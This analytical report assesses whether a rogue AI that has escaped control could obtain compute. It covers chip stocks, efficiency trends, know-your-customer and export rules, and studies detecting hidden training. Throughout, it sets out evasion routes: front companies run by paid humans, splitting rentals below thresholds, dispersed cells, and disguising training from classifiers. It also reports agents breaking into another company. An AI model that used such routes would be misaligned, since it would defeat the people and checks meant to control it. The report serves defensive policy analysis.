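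The ban also wouldn't limit the total number of GPUs a rogue AI could obtain. A thousand clusters of 160 GPUs would contain 160,000 GPUs, and no cluster would come near the threshold. A limit on cluster size makes it harder to train a successor, because training needs many closely connected chips, but it doesn't restrict the number of copies already running. Defenders who want to cap the number of copies have to count each customer's GPUs across all sellers and recognise when several customers are really the same one.

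### Is paying for compute easy to stop?

The sceptic in the 2024 debate thought it would be hard to stop a rogue AI's crimes but relatively easy to stop its payments for compute. If so, defenders could tolerate some theft and fraud, because the AI could not use the proceeds to run more copies of itself.

Other participants doubted that legitimate compute was so easy to restrict. One pointed out that defenders would have to stop people from buying or renting single eight-GPU machines. Another had rented three of them the week before without any identity check. That is one anecdote about the 2024 market, but seven rentals of that size would have supplied the whole 160-GPU cluster.

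The researcher who doubted that all rogue AIs could be stopped described several ways a rogue AI could get around stricter sellers. It could hire people to buy graphics cards in shops, have online orders delivered through intermediaries, or recruit people to set up fake AI start-ups that buy chips. It might also buy from sellers in countries with looser rules. It could then look for data-centre operators who ask few questions to host its machines, or put them in ordinary office buildings.

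An office installation needs a modest amount of power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so an eight-GPU machine needs about 11 kilowatts, similar to an electric car charger. The full cluster needs about 225 kilowatts, which would be conspicuous in a small office but not if spread across twenty of them. The machines would then again have to communicate over slow links.

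Nothing on this list requires superhuman ability, but a rogue AI would need people's help with nearly all of it. Every buyer, courier and nominal company director might talk to the police or keep the hardware. The sceptic made a similar point about labour in general, arguing that the more of it a rogue AI has, the easier it is to detect.

In reply to worries about detection, the other researcher suggested that a rogue AI could operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, and compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks that governments have struggled to eliminate. Cells are expensive because each needs enough hardware to run the model by itself. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, one 160-GPU cell costs about $2.8 million a year, and a hundred cost about $280 million. With an open model that fits on 16 GPUs, a hundred cells would cost about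 $28 million a year. A rogue AI therefore has to choose between running the best model it can get and spreading itself widely enough to survive raids.

Competition could also reduce a rogue AI's income. Companies will keep adding AI agents under human control for as long as the agents earn more than their compute costs. This lowers the price of the agents' work and raises the price of compute. A rogue AI selling the same services would get the same low price while also paying for concealment, so it might earn too little to reach the replication threshold. Recent prices fit this argument. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. In May, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that hourly GPU prices had risen about 30% that year.

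Crime weakens the competition argument, because law-abiding companies don't bid down the returns from fraud or extortion. Stealing compute weakens it further, because a thief doesn't pay the market price. But owners of expensive GPUs have a stronger reason to notice unauthorized use than owners of neglected office computers, so the stolen machines that are easiest to keep using may be the ones least suited to running large models.

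The claim that payments are easy to stop is more plausible for large sums than for small ones. An ordinary business could spend a few million dollars a year on compute. Renting 160,000 GPUs at the same price, about $2 per GPU-hour, would cost a rogue population $2.8 billion a year, and few customers spending that much could stay anonymous.

### The world's stock of chips

Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure doesn't account for differences in memory or in how well a chip suits a particular task.

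By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Some were not yet running, because chips take time to install. If installation lags sales by three months, about 16 million were in operation, and if it lags by six months, about 12 million. The hypothetical 160-GPU cluster is 0.001% of the larger estimate, and no plausible control on chips could rule out a leak of that size.

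Ownership of this stock is concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. Owners outside China, other than the five largest American ones, had almost a quarter of the stock, or nearly 5 million H100-equivalents. Most of that probably belongs to smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. CoreWeave is the largest of these, and Epoch AI counts dozens more. Other owners include national laboratories and companies that buy their own chips for privacy or control.

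The largest companies also know less about what their chips are doing than their share of ownership suggests. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and much of that serves outside customers. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out again. Because ownership is concentrated, regulators have only a few companies to deal with, but each of those companies has to judge an enormous number of customers.

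The published totals leave out some of the hardware most useful to someone avoiding attention. They cover AI chips for data centres, so they exclude the gaming cards discussed in the 2024 debate. The headline figures for China also exclude smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist, cited by Epoch AI, estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 in breach of American export controls, though with wide uncertainty. That would be enough for about 600 clusters of 160 chips, although A100s are slower than H100s. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap with the largest American companies. A rogue AI that had similar success with smugglers could get enough chips to survive, but too few to compete.

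A rogue population with 1% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025 would have had 160,000 H100-equivalents, far less than the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at that time, roughly ten times as much, and Anthropic probably more than 1 million. Together with xAI, they used 20 to 30% of the world's operating compute. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued and the rogue population's compute stayed the same, the rogue population would have about a fortieth as much as OpenAI a year later.

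A rogue AI would have to grow very fast to keep its share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock roughly tripled in 2025, so a rogue population that doubled its chips that year would have lost a third of its share. Sales growth has slowed since a surge in 2023, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has still risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These figures support the sceptic's position, and also the other side's concession that rogue AIs would be increasingly shut out.

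Further concentration of compute could put rogue AIs in a worse position. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the total triples, Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration and doubts that such growth could last unless economic growth accelerated dramatically. But slower concentration would still leave fewer chips with the small, lightly supervised sellers that a rogue AI would probably prefer.

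### How a fixed cap weakens

A fixed cap on compute becomes less effective as the compute needed for a given ability falls. Published estimates put the annual reduction at about threefold, about sixfold, or anywhere from 16-fold to 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Some measure how quickly new methods reduce the compute needed for a fixed score on a test of language prediction, while others measure how much less compute a later developer needs to match an ability that someone else has already demonstrated. Later developers may improve much faster than the first developer did because they can learn from its model's outputs, for instance by training a small model to imitate a larger one.

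A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years at the threefold rate, or about 280 at the sixfold rate. If regulators had capped the rogue AI at 1,000 chips, it could do the run after about two years and one month at the lower rate, or about one year and three months at the higher one. To keep the original margin, regulators would have to lower the cap at the same pace. After two years at the sixfold rate, the cap would be 28 chips, about as many as in three or four rented machines.

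Grok 4, a model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. If each H100 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak in the 16-bit format that developers often use for training, the 160-GPU cluster would need about 250 years to match that. A rogue AI with only that cluster is therefore a long way from training its own frontier model, but two years of progress would cut the time to 28 years at the threefold rate, or seven years at the sixfold rate.

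Models that need less compute to train also tend to be smaller and need less compute to run. Developers often increase a model's size and its training data together, so when the training compute needed for a given ability falls ninefold, the model might shrink to about a third of its former size. By that rough rule, two years at the threefold rate would reduce the twenty machines in the serving estimate to seven.

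Regulators can make a compute cap less effective by choosing the wrong unit. A cap of 10,000 chips permits 2.3 times as much compute if the chips are TPUv7s instead of H100s. Even a cap on operations per second could allow more agent work over time. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

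According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That is faster than most estimates of how quickly the compute needed has fallen. The price drops also reflect cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so they can't be used as substitutes for the efficiency rates above. They matter mainly to a rogue AI that buys access to someone else's model instead of running its own.

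### Upgrading without training

A rogue AI may not need to train a successor, because it could download a stronger open-weight model whenever a company released one. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A rogue population confined to small clusters could stay about that far behind the frontier in hacking as long as companies kept releasing such models.

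This makes the 2024 argument about self-improvement less reassuring. The sceptic was right that a rogue AI would struggle to match the leading laboratories' research with its own compute, but it could use research that others had paid for. A new model it downloaded might not share its goals, so a rogue AI that cared about those goals would have to retrain the model or use it only as a tool. Retraining takes far less compute than training a model from scratch, and a cap of a few hundred chips might not prevent it.

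### Training across distant sites

Rules on large clusters are based on the assumption that serious training happens in one place. The usual training method works best that way, because the chips combine their updates to the model after every step. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, one full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 20 terabytes, which would take about five and a half hours to send over the 1 GB/s link from the serving estimate. That link is fast enough for running the model, which requires sending only 32 kilobytes per token.

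In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that reduces communication between sites by having each one train by itself for hundreds of steps before they combine their results. In the team's experiments, training this way on eight groups of chips worked as well as conventional training and needed 500 times less communication. On the 10-trillion-parameter model, a reduction of that size would cut the average delay per step from hours to about 40 seconds. By the end of 2024 the company Prime Intellect had used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on machines spread over three continents.

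That model was a thousandth of the size of the one in the serving estimate, so it needed far less memory. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store the updates and several running totals as well as the weights. DiLoCo in its basic form also requires every site to hold a complete copy. That takes 160 gigabytes for 10 billion parameters, which two H100s can provide, but 160 terabytes for 10 trillion, so every site would need 2,000 H100s. Spreading such a run across sites would hide it from a rule that covers only 10,000 chips in one building, but each site would still need enough chips to be a substantial customer.

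Distributed training therefore weakens a cap on cluster size more than a cap on total compute. A rogue AI that splits a run among ten sites still needs about as many chip-hours as it would at one site, and probably more. It also has to keep the sites running for months while people look for them.

### Who gains from efficiency

The leading companies use the same improvements and have far more compute to apply them to. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown develop this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As efficiency improves, more actors can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), but every actor also gets a better model from the compute it already has (the performance effect). Those who invest most in compute can therefore keep reaching new abilities first, even as older ones spread.

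If a rogue AI is denied more compute, a leading company's advantage gives defenders time. Suppose the company trains with 10,000 times the compute of a rogue AI whose compute never grows. After the company reaches a new ability, the rogue AI needs about eight years to reach it if efficiency improves threefold a year, or about five if it improves sixfold. Meanwhile, the company could use its model to find and repair weaknesses that a rogue AI would otherwise exploit. These estimates assume that the rogue AI learns of every new method immediately, so the delay would be longer if companies kept their methods secret.

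Such a lead helps only if defenders use it, and only against harms that a stronger defence can prevent. The ability to design a dangerous pathogen, for example, is no safer because someone else had it eight years earlier. The lead also shrinks from years to months if another developer releases the weights of a comparable model. Open models trail by six to seven months in cyber abilities, so decisions about what to publish may affect how long defenders have more than any cap on the rogue AI's chips would.

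## Legal rules on who may buy or rent AI chips

A cloud company can't knowingly refuse a rogue AI unless it finds out who its customers are. Checks cost money and drive some customers away, so most proposals would make them compulsory. In 2023 American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity, even before renting out the most advanced AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government create such a duty, modelled on the rules for banks. One reason it gave was that Chinese companies could rent chips that American law stopped them from buying. Since then, lawmakers and officials have mostly shared this concern, and few of the resulting rules would stop a rogue AI.

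### Checks on the largest customers

In Egan and Heim's scheme, a cloud company would keep a running total of the operations each customer's rented chips could perform. It already bills by the chip-hour, so it could work out the total without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer approaching a threshold would have to pass a check before crossing it. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. The government would revise the threshold as training methods improved.

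As under the stricter bank rules described earlier, the cloud company checks who the customer is and what it wants the service for, then keeps watching for use that doesn't match this information. The customer supplies its registered name and address, proof of incorporation, a tax number and a list of directors. It also names its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and gives their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The cloud company reports high-risk customers to the government, including those that are on sanctions lists, have unclear funding, or want far more compute than leading models usually need.

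The government could also order a cloud company to refuse or cut off a customer. Egan and Heim see this as an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a government can't take back a chip that has left the country.

They mention in a footnote that a rogue AI model behaving like a computer worm might seek compute to copy itself, so providers should make sure that their customers are legitimate legal entities. This would stop an AI that tried to open an account in its own name. It might not stop one that rented through a company, because a company is a legal entity and setting one up takes little more than a form, a fee and a person willing to sign.

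Egan and Heim's definition of a beneficial owner creates another gap. It comes from the US Treasury, which counts any individual who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. An AI that makes all of a company's decisions is not an individual, so the company could list only its human shareholder and still fill in the form truthfully. American shell companies have also become harder to check, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its register.

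Most rogue AIs would never use enough compute to trigger the check. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. At $2 per GPU-hour, that buys 25 million GPU-hours, which the 160-GPU cluster described earlier would take about 18 years to use. Egan and Heim also designed the scheme to oversee the training of new models and left out the compute for running existing ones, which a rogue AI needs first.

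*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) went further and described four roles for cloud companies. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify customers' identities and some of their activities, and enforce rules by restricting access. One of its examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. That would work better against a rogue AI than an identity check, because it depends on what the software does rather than who signed the contract. But the cloud company would have to notice the behavior, usually without seeing inside the customer's workload.

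Heim and colleagues also argue that an AI developer shouldn't be able to avoid the rules by classing its compute use as internal. Egan and Heim had also suggested that large technology companies could monitor and keep records of their own AI compute. Such a duty would cover a rogue deployment inside the developer's own data centre, although the developer would be keeping records on itself.

### The American cloud identification rule

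The US government had already started on a narrower version. In January 2021, after hackers broke into American government networks through the software company SolarWinds, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers. Industry resisted and the work stalled. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 revived it and added a requirement to report the training of large models. The department published a draft rule in January 2024.

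According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the draft required cloud companies to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and to identify beneficial owners. It also covered resellers, which buy capacity from a large cloud company and sell it on. If a foreign customer was going to train a large model, the cloud company had to report the expected compute, the start and end dates, and the customer's security practices. The government could order a cloud company to close or refuse to open an account for a malicious foreign hacker.

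The identity check would have applied to every foreign customer, even one renting a single machine. American customers were exempt. A cloud company would have had to ask all its customers something to tell which ones were foreign, but an American company with an American owner could have answered honestly and faced no further questions.

The department had hoped to issue a final rule by the end of 2024, but it had not done so when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training. It did not cover Trump's own 2021 order, but in 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still expected growing calls for know-your-customer rules for AI.

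### The rule on remote access

Controls on selling chips have been in force for longer. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement also covers those companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

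The rules on renting were less clear. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had advised that a company providing computing power was not exporting anything to the user. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore that they could not buy. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) addressed part of the problem by making some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China conditional on the buyer screening its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

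Congress has considered a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act. It would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled chips when their use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House of Representatives passed the bill, but by mid-November it had been pending in the Senate for more than ten months (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but the Remote Access Security Act was not among them (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

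The Commerce Department issued an interim final rule without waiting for the Senate. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide significant compute to a company from an embargoed country. Data centres also need a licence to start serving such customers with chips they already have, and those that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to get one.

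"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that reaching this threshold takes 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The 160-GPU cluster is about a fifth of the threshold, so even a Chinese company could rent four such clusters from one data centre without triggering the licence requirement.

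The threshold measures capacity, so it applies to running models as well as training them. But a customer who stays below it can rent indefinitely, whereas under Egan and Heim's running total the same customer would eventually reach the limit. The count also covers only one data centre, or several that pool their resources and share work as a single system. Independent copies of a rogue AI don't need to share work, so they could run in unconnected data centres that the rule counts separately.

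The rule is stricter about what suppliers must find out. A chip seller must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use and must resolve the doubt before going ahead. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers from permitted countries if they train or provide models for companies from embargoed ones.

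These duties could help expose a front company, but only one with ties to a restricted country. Suppose a rogue AI uses a Delaware company to rent 160 H100s in Ohio. Nobody has exported the chips, the company has no foreign owner, and the rental is far below the threshold. Any one of these facts would put the rental outside the rule.

A second part of the rule might unintentionally inconvenience a rogue AI. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. The 12-million threshold doesn't apply to these shipments, so an AI-run company in Singapore that ordered a few servers could face a licence review. It could avoid the review if it had an American parent company, but the supplier would then have to send the government monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced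 Computing* (2026) describes these reports, which must include the buyer's name, its ultimate parent, and the type and number of chips. They would give investigators a record of purchases too small to meet the rule's main threshold.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed new powers from Congress. It then issued the rule without them, so its authority over computing services is uncertain.

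### Tracking the chips

Another approach is to track the chips themselves, as the Chip Security Act, one of the three bills bound for the defence package, would do. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, said that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia, acting on its own, already requires data-centre partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system if they want to keep their official status, and to provide 51% of their services to clients outside China.

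Location data can show that a chip bound for Singapore has ended up in Shenzhen, but not who is using it. If a rogue AI rented chips in an ordinary data centre, the chips would be where they were supposed to be. Tracking would be more useful against an AI that bought its own hardware. If investigators identified one of its front companies, they could get the serial numbers from the seller and look for the machines. This would work only if the tracking covered chips inside the United States and continued after the buyer took them off Nvidia's network.

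The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of powerful models, who must notify the European Commission once training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't require cloud companies to check who rents their chips. The UK has no frontier AI law to which it could add such a requirement. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to a second-hand report, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

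China comes closest to a general identity check. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as internet access and domain names, and large Chinese cloud companies make customers verify their names. These checks cover domestic customers and small rentals, which most American measures don't. A rogue AI would still pass them if a real person opened the account for it.

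### What each measure would catch

The table compares the measures on the points that matter most for a rogue AI. The last column covers a company whose owner and director are real people who do whatever the AI tells them.

| Measure | Small rentals? | Domestic customers? | Purpose or identity? | Would the AI-run company pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme (proposed 2023) | No, only training on the scale of GPT-4 | Yes | Verifies identity; asks about purpose and monitors it loosely | Yes, below the threshold; above it, with a plausible business and funding |
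| US cloud identification rule (drafted 2024) | Yes, for identity | No | Identity, plus reports on large training runs | Yes |
| Remote Access Security Act (pending) | Depends on later rules | No, aimed at foreign adversaries | Depends on later rules | Yes, if it is American |
| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | No, only above about 758 H100s | No | Headquarters, ownership and end customers | Yes, without ties to an embargoed country |
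| US licences for five countries (November 2026) | Covers shipments of chips, not rentals | No | Destination and buyer's headquarters | Yes, with an American parent; otherwise it may face a licence review |
| Chip tracking | Follows chips, not customers | Nvidia's scheme may; Warren's proposal covers exports | Neither, only location | Yes |
| Chinese real-name rules | Yes | Yes | Identity | Yes |

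The AI-run company does well on the checks because they look for a hostile government or company behind the customer. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists dangers including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and tries to prevent them by restricting companies from particular countries. An AI system has no nationality, headquarters or parent company, but a human accomplice can supply all three and choose ones that the rules permit.

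### Covering autonomous software

In the United States, the first obstacle to covering autonomous software is legal. Export controls apply only to exports, and the emergency-powers law behind the 2024 draft covers threats that come largely from abroad. Neither gives the government an obvious way to regulate an American company renting chips in Ohio. Heim and colleagues recommended extending identity checks to domestic customers who use compute on the scale of frontier training. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to extend the checks to small rentals as well.

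The FRONTIER Act, the bill closest to the subject, puts its duties on developers. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the bill, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Kasanmascheff describes a later draft as a federal minimum standard for the safety of powerful models. Better containment could prevent an escape, but it wouldn't help a cloud company recognise a rogue AI that was already renting from it.

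A law meant to deny chips to rogue AI would have to require checks on who operates a workload as well as who owns the company renting the chips. For example, a named person could have to certify that they control the software and can stop it, and the cloud company could test this by asking them, without warning, to pause the workload within an hour. The test would expose stolen identities and directors who had lost interest, but not a paid helper who passed the request to the AI, because the AI could pause for long enough to satisfy the cloud company.

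An identity check makes copying more expensive even if a rogue AI can pay someone to pass it. In the earlier invented example, a copy earned $20 a day after expenses and needed $400 to set up a successor, so it had to survive for 20 days to replace itself. If it also had to pay someone $600 to open an account, it would need to survive for 50 days. But if each account held ten copies, the check would add only $60 per copy, and each would need to survive for only 23 days. Identity checks therefore work best when cloud companies limit the size of new accounts, or close an entire account after catching one copy in it.

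Cloud companies would also have to share information with each other, since a rogue AI could rent a little computing power from each of them. Banks face the same problem with customers who split up large cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Egan and Heim propose this kind of sharing to find cloud customers who split their purchases, but they warn that American competition law may restrict it between rivals.

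The power to cut off service would also need a different trigger. The 2024 draft let the government act against malicious foreign hackers, while Egan and Heim's list of high-risk customers relies heavily on sanctions and links to particular countries. To act against a rogue AI, a cloud company would need permission to suspend a workload because of its behaviour before anyone had established who was responsible for it. Honest customers would need a quick way to appeal, since a fault in the monitoring could shut down a legitimate business.

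These rules would achieve little without penalties. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and most banks neglected them. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks filed far more reports and customers tried much harder to avoid being reported.

### Privacy, cost and the choice of threshold

The Cato Institute opposes broad know-your-customer rules for AI, largely because of that experience with banks. It reports that in a single year American bank-reporting rules cost $59 billion in compliance and generated 28 million reports, but led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, about one for every 100,000 reports. That ratio understates the value of the reports, because other agencies use them too and they may keep some criminals away from banks. Egan and Heim, who favour such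 checks for compute, don't disagree much about the expense, citing a compliance cost of $40.7 billion for the United States in 2022.

Cato's privacy objection depends on what companies record. Its main example is an AI developer that has to track customers who use its models for cybersecurity work. Those records could reveal which companies had unrepaired weaknesses, giving anyone who stole them a list of targets. Researchers might also stop asking legitimate questions if they knew the government could read them. A rule for renting chips can avoid most of these problems by requiring companies to record only identities and chip-hours. The records would still be a valuable collection of home addresses and identity numbers, and they would show the government which companies were training large models. According to Allison and Triolo, French experts objected to the 2024 plans because they feared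 for privacy and trade secrets and thought the rules could strengthen American dominance in AI.

Cato also expects evasion to be easier than in banking, because customers can spread their work over several accounts and companies, or run open-weight models on their own hardware. It concludes that checks would select for honesty more than they would catch criminals. This is a serious problem for denial, since a rogue AI would have a strong motive to lie and could fill in forms with almost no effort.

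Cato would rather try tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity first. Fines and prison sentences can't punish software, but they might deter people from letting it use their names. Better security would help against the theft of compute from legitimate users, which customer checks can't address. Cato accepts identity checks in narrow cases, such as when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

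Supporters can answer much of the cost and privacy objection by setting the threshold high. Egan and Heim expected their threshold to affect only a handful of models at first, all from companies that could easily afford the paperwork. But a high threshold, like the ban on large clusters discussed earlier, makes it harder to train a frontier model while still letting a rogue AI rent enough chips to run many copies of itself.

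A compromise would be a light identity check on medium-sized rentals and a full investigation only of the largest. Suppose the light check costs $100 per customer. At $2 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU machine costs about $11,700 a month, so the check would add less than 1% to the first month's bill. For a student who rents one GPU for five hours, the check would cost ten times as much as the rental. Starting the check at eight GPUs would exempt the student but cover each of the twenty machines in the 160-GPU cluster. A rogue AI could avoid the check only by renting smaller machines, which would limit it to smaller models or to slow connections between machines.

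## Studies of what GPU providers can detect

After a rogue AI passes or gets around an identity check, the cloud company can still watch how it uses the machines. Cloud companies generally can't inspect a customer's code or data, because they design their services to keep both private. But they collect plenty of other information to bill customers and keep the hardware running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and assessed which of this information a customer could falsify.

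### Signals that don't require reading customer data

Billing records are the hardest evidence to falsify. The provider knows what chips a customer rented, how many, and for how long, and this sets an upper limit on how much computation the customer can have done. A customer who rented 16 GPUs for a month can't have trained a frontier model but could have run an open-weight one. The bill would be the same whether a company or a rogue AI was behind the account.

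Providers can learn more about the type of work from power draw. When many chips train a model together, their power use peaks at the same moments, whereas the load from running a model varies with its users' requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of power capacity spare at its peaks and running models left about 21%.

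Providers can also see how much data a customer's machines send, and to which addresses, even if they can't read the data. Heavy traffic between machines suggests either training or a model too big for one machine. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to exchange little data with the outside internet. An agent that browses the web would contact many outside addresses, but so would other services, such as a price-comparison site.

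Account history is probably the best guide to whether a person is in charge of an account. It includes payment cards, login times, devices and internet addresses. Ten accounts opened from the same device probably have one owner, and an account that nobody logs into by hand may be running unattended. But many honest companies also automate their accounts, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this information.

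### Telling training from other work

Most researchers who classify GPU workloads are trying to tell whether a customer is training a model. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, using data on more than 3,000 workloads from a computing cluster at MIT. They caution that researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, so the data were tidier than a real cloud company's. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if every mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

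In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report every second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Of these, 867 trained an AI model, 352 ran one, and the rest did other work such as graphics and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a vote among 400 decision trees, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

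Rahman and Tajdari disguised the training in 421 of the training runs. Over five rounds, they devised new disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them. At first, the classifier caught as little as 6% of the training under some disguises. Once retrained, it caught an average of 95.2% under disguises it had not been trained on. It did worst, catching 43 to 87%, when the disguise exploited knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, though no test used more than eight GPUs.

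A customer who controls a machine's software might be able to forge these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier used 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other workloads. It distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered.

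Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The disguises slowed the training by 28 to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the fourth, which retrained a small part of a model between periods of ordinary use. Adding a rule to detect a brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind.

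A single power meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install than a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines this approach using computer-generated power traces, and notes that some other loads look like training. In a shared data centre, a single meter also couldn't show which customer was doing the training.

These methods could help prevent a rogue AI from training a successor, but they are less useful against copies that are already running. The physical signals depend on the calculation, not on who ordered it, and a rogue AI running itself on rented GPUs does the same kind of calculation as a start-up running a chatbot. None of these studies tried to distinguish an unattended agent from an ordinary business. Another concern is that the most effective disguise hides the kind of light retraining that a rogue AI might use to adapt a downloaded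 model.

### Lessons from covert mining

Covert cryptocurrency miners are in some ways a closer parallel to a rogue AI, since they use computers without the owner's permission and have a reason to hide. In *CryptoGuard* (2025), Park, Kim and colleagues ran 123 samples of real mining malware on Linux virtual machines, alongside ordinary server programs. Some of the malware limited its processor use or kept changing the ID number the system uses to track it.

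CryptoGuard records the requests that programs make to the operating system. It first looks for suspicious machines and then for the program responsible. Its F1-scores, which combine the share of miners caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged about 96% for the first stage and about 92% for the second. One version of the first stage caught about 95% of the samples from infected machines and wrongly flagged about 2.4% of those from clean ones.

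These figures may be too optimistic, because Park and colleagues trained and tested the first stage on different parts of the same five-minute runs, and all but 23 of the malware samples came from one family. A more basic limitation for catching a rogue AI is that the method needs software inside the customer's machine. The owner of a hijacked server would be glad to install it, but a rogue AI that had rented its own server could refuse or try to disable it.

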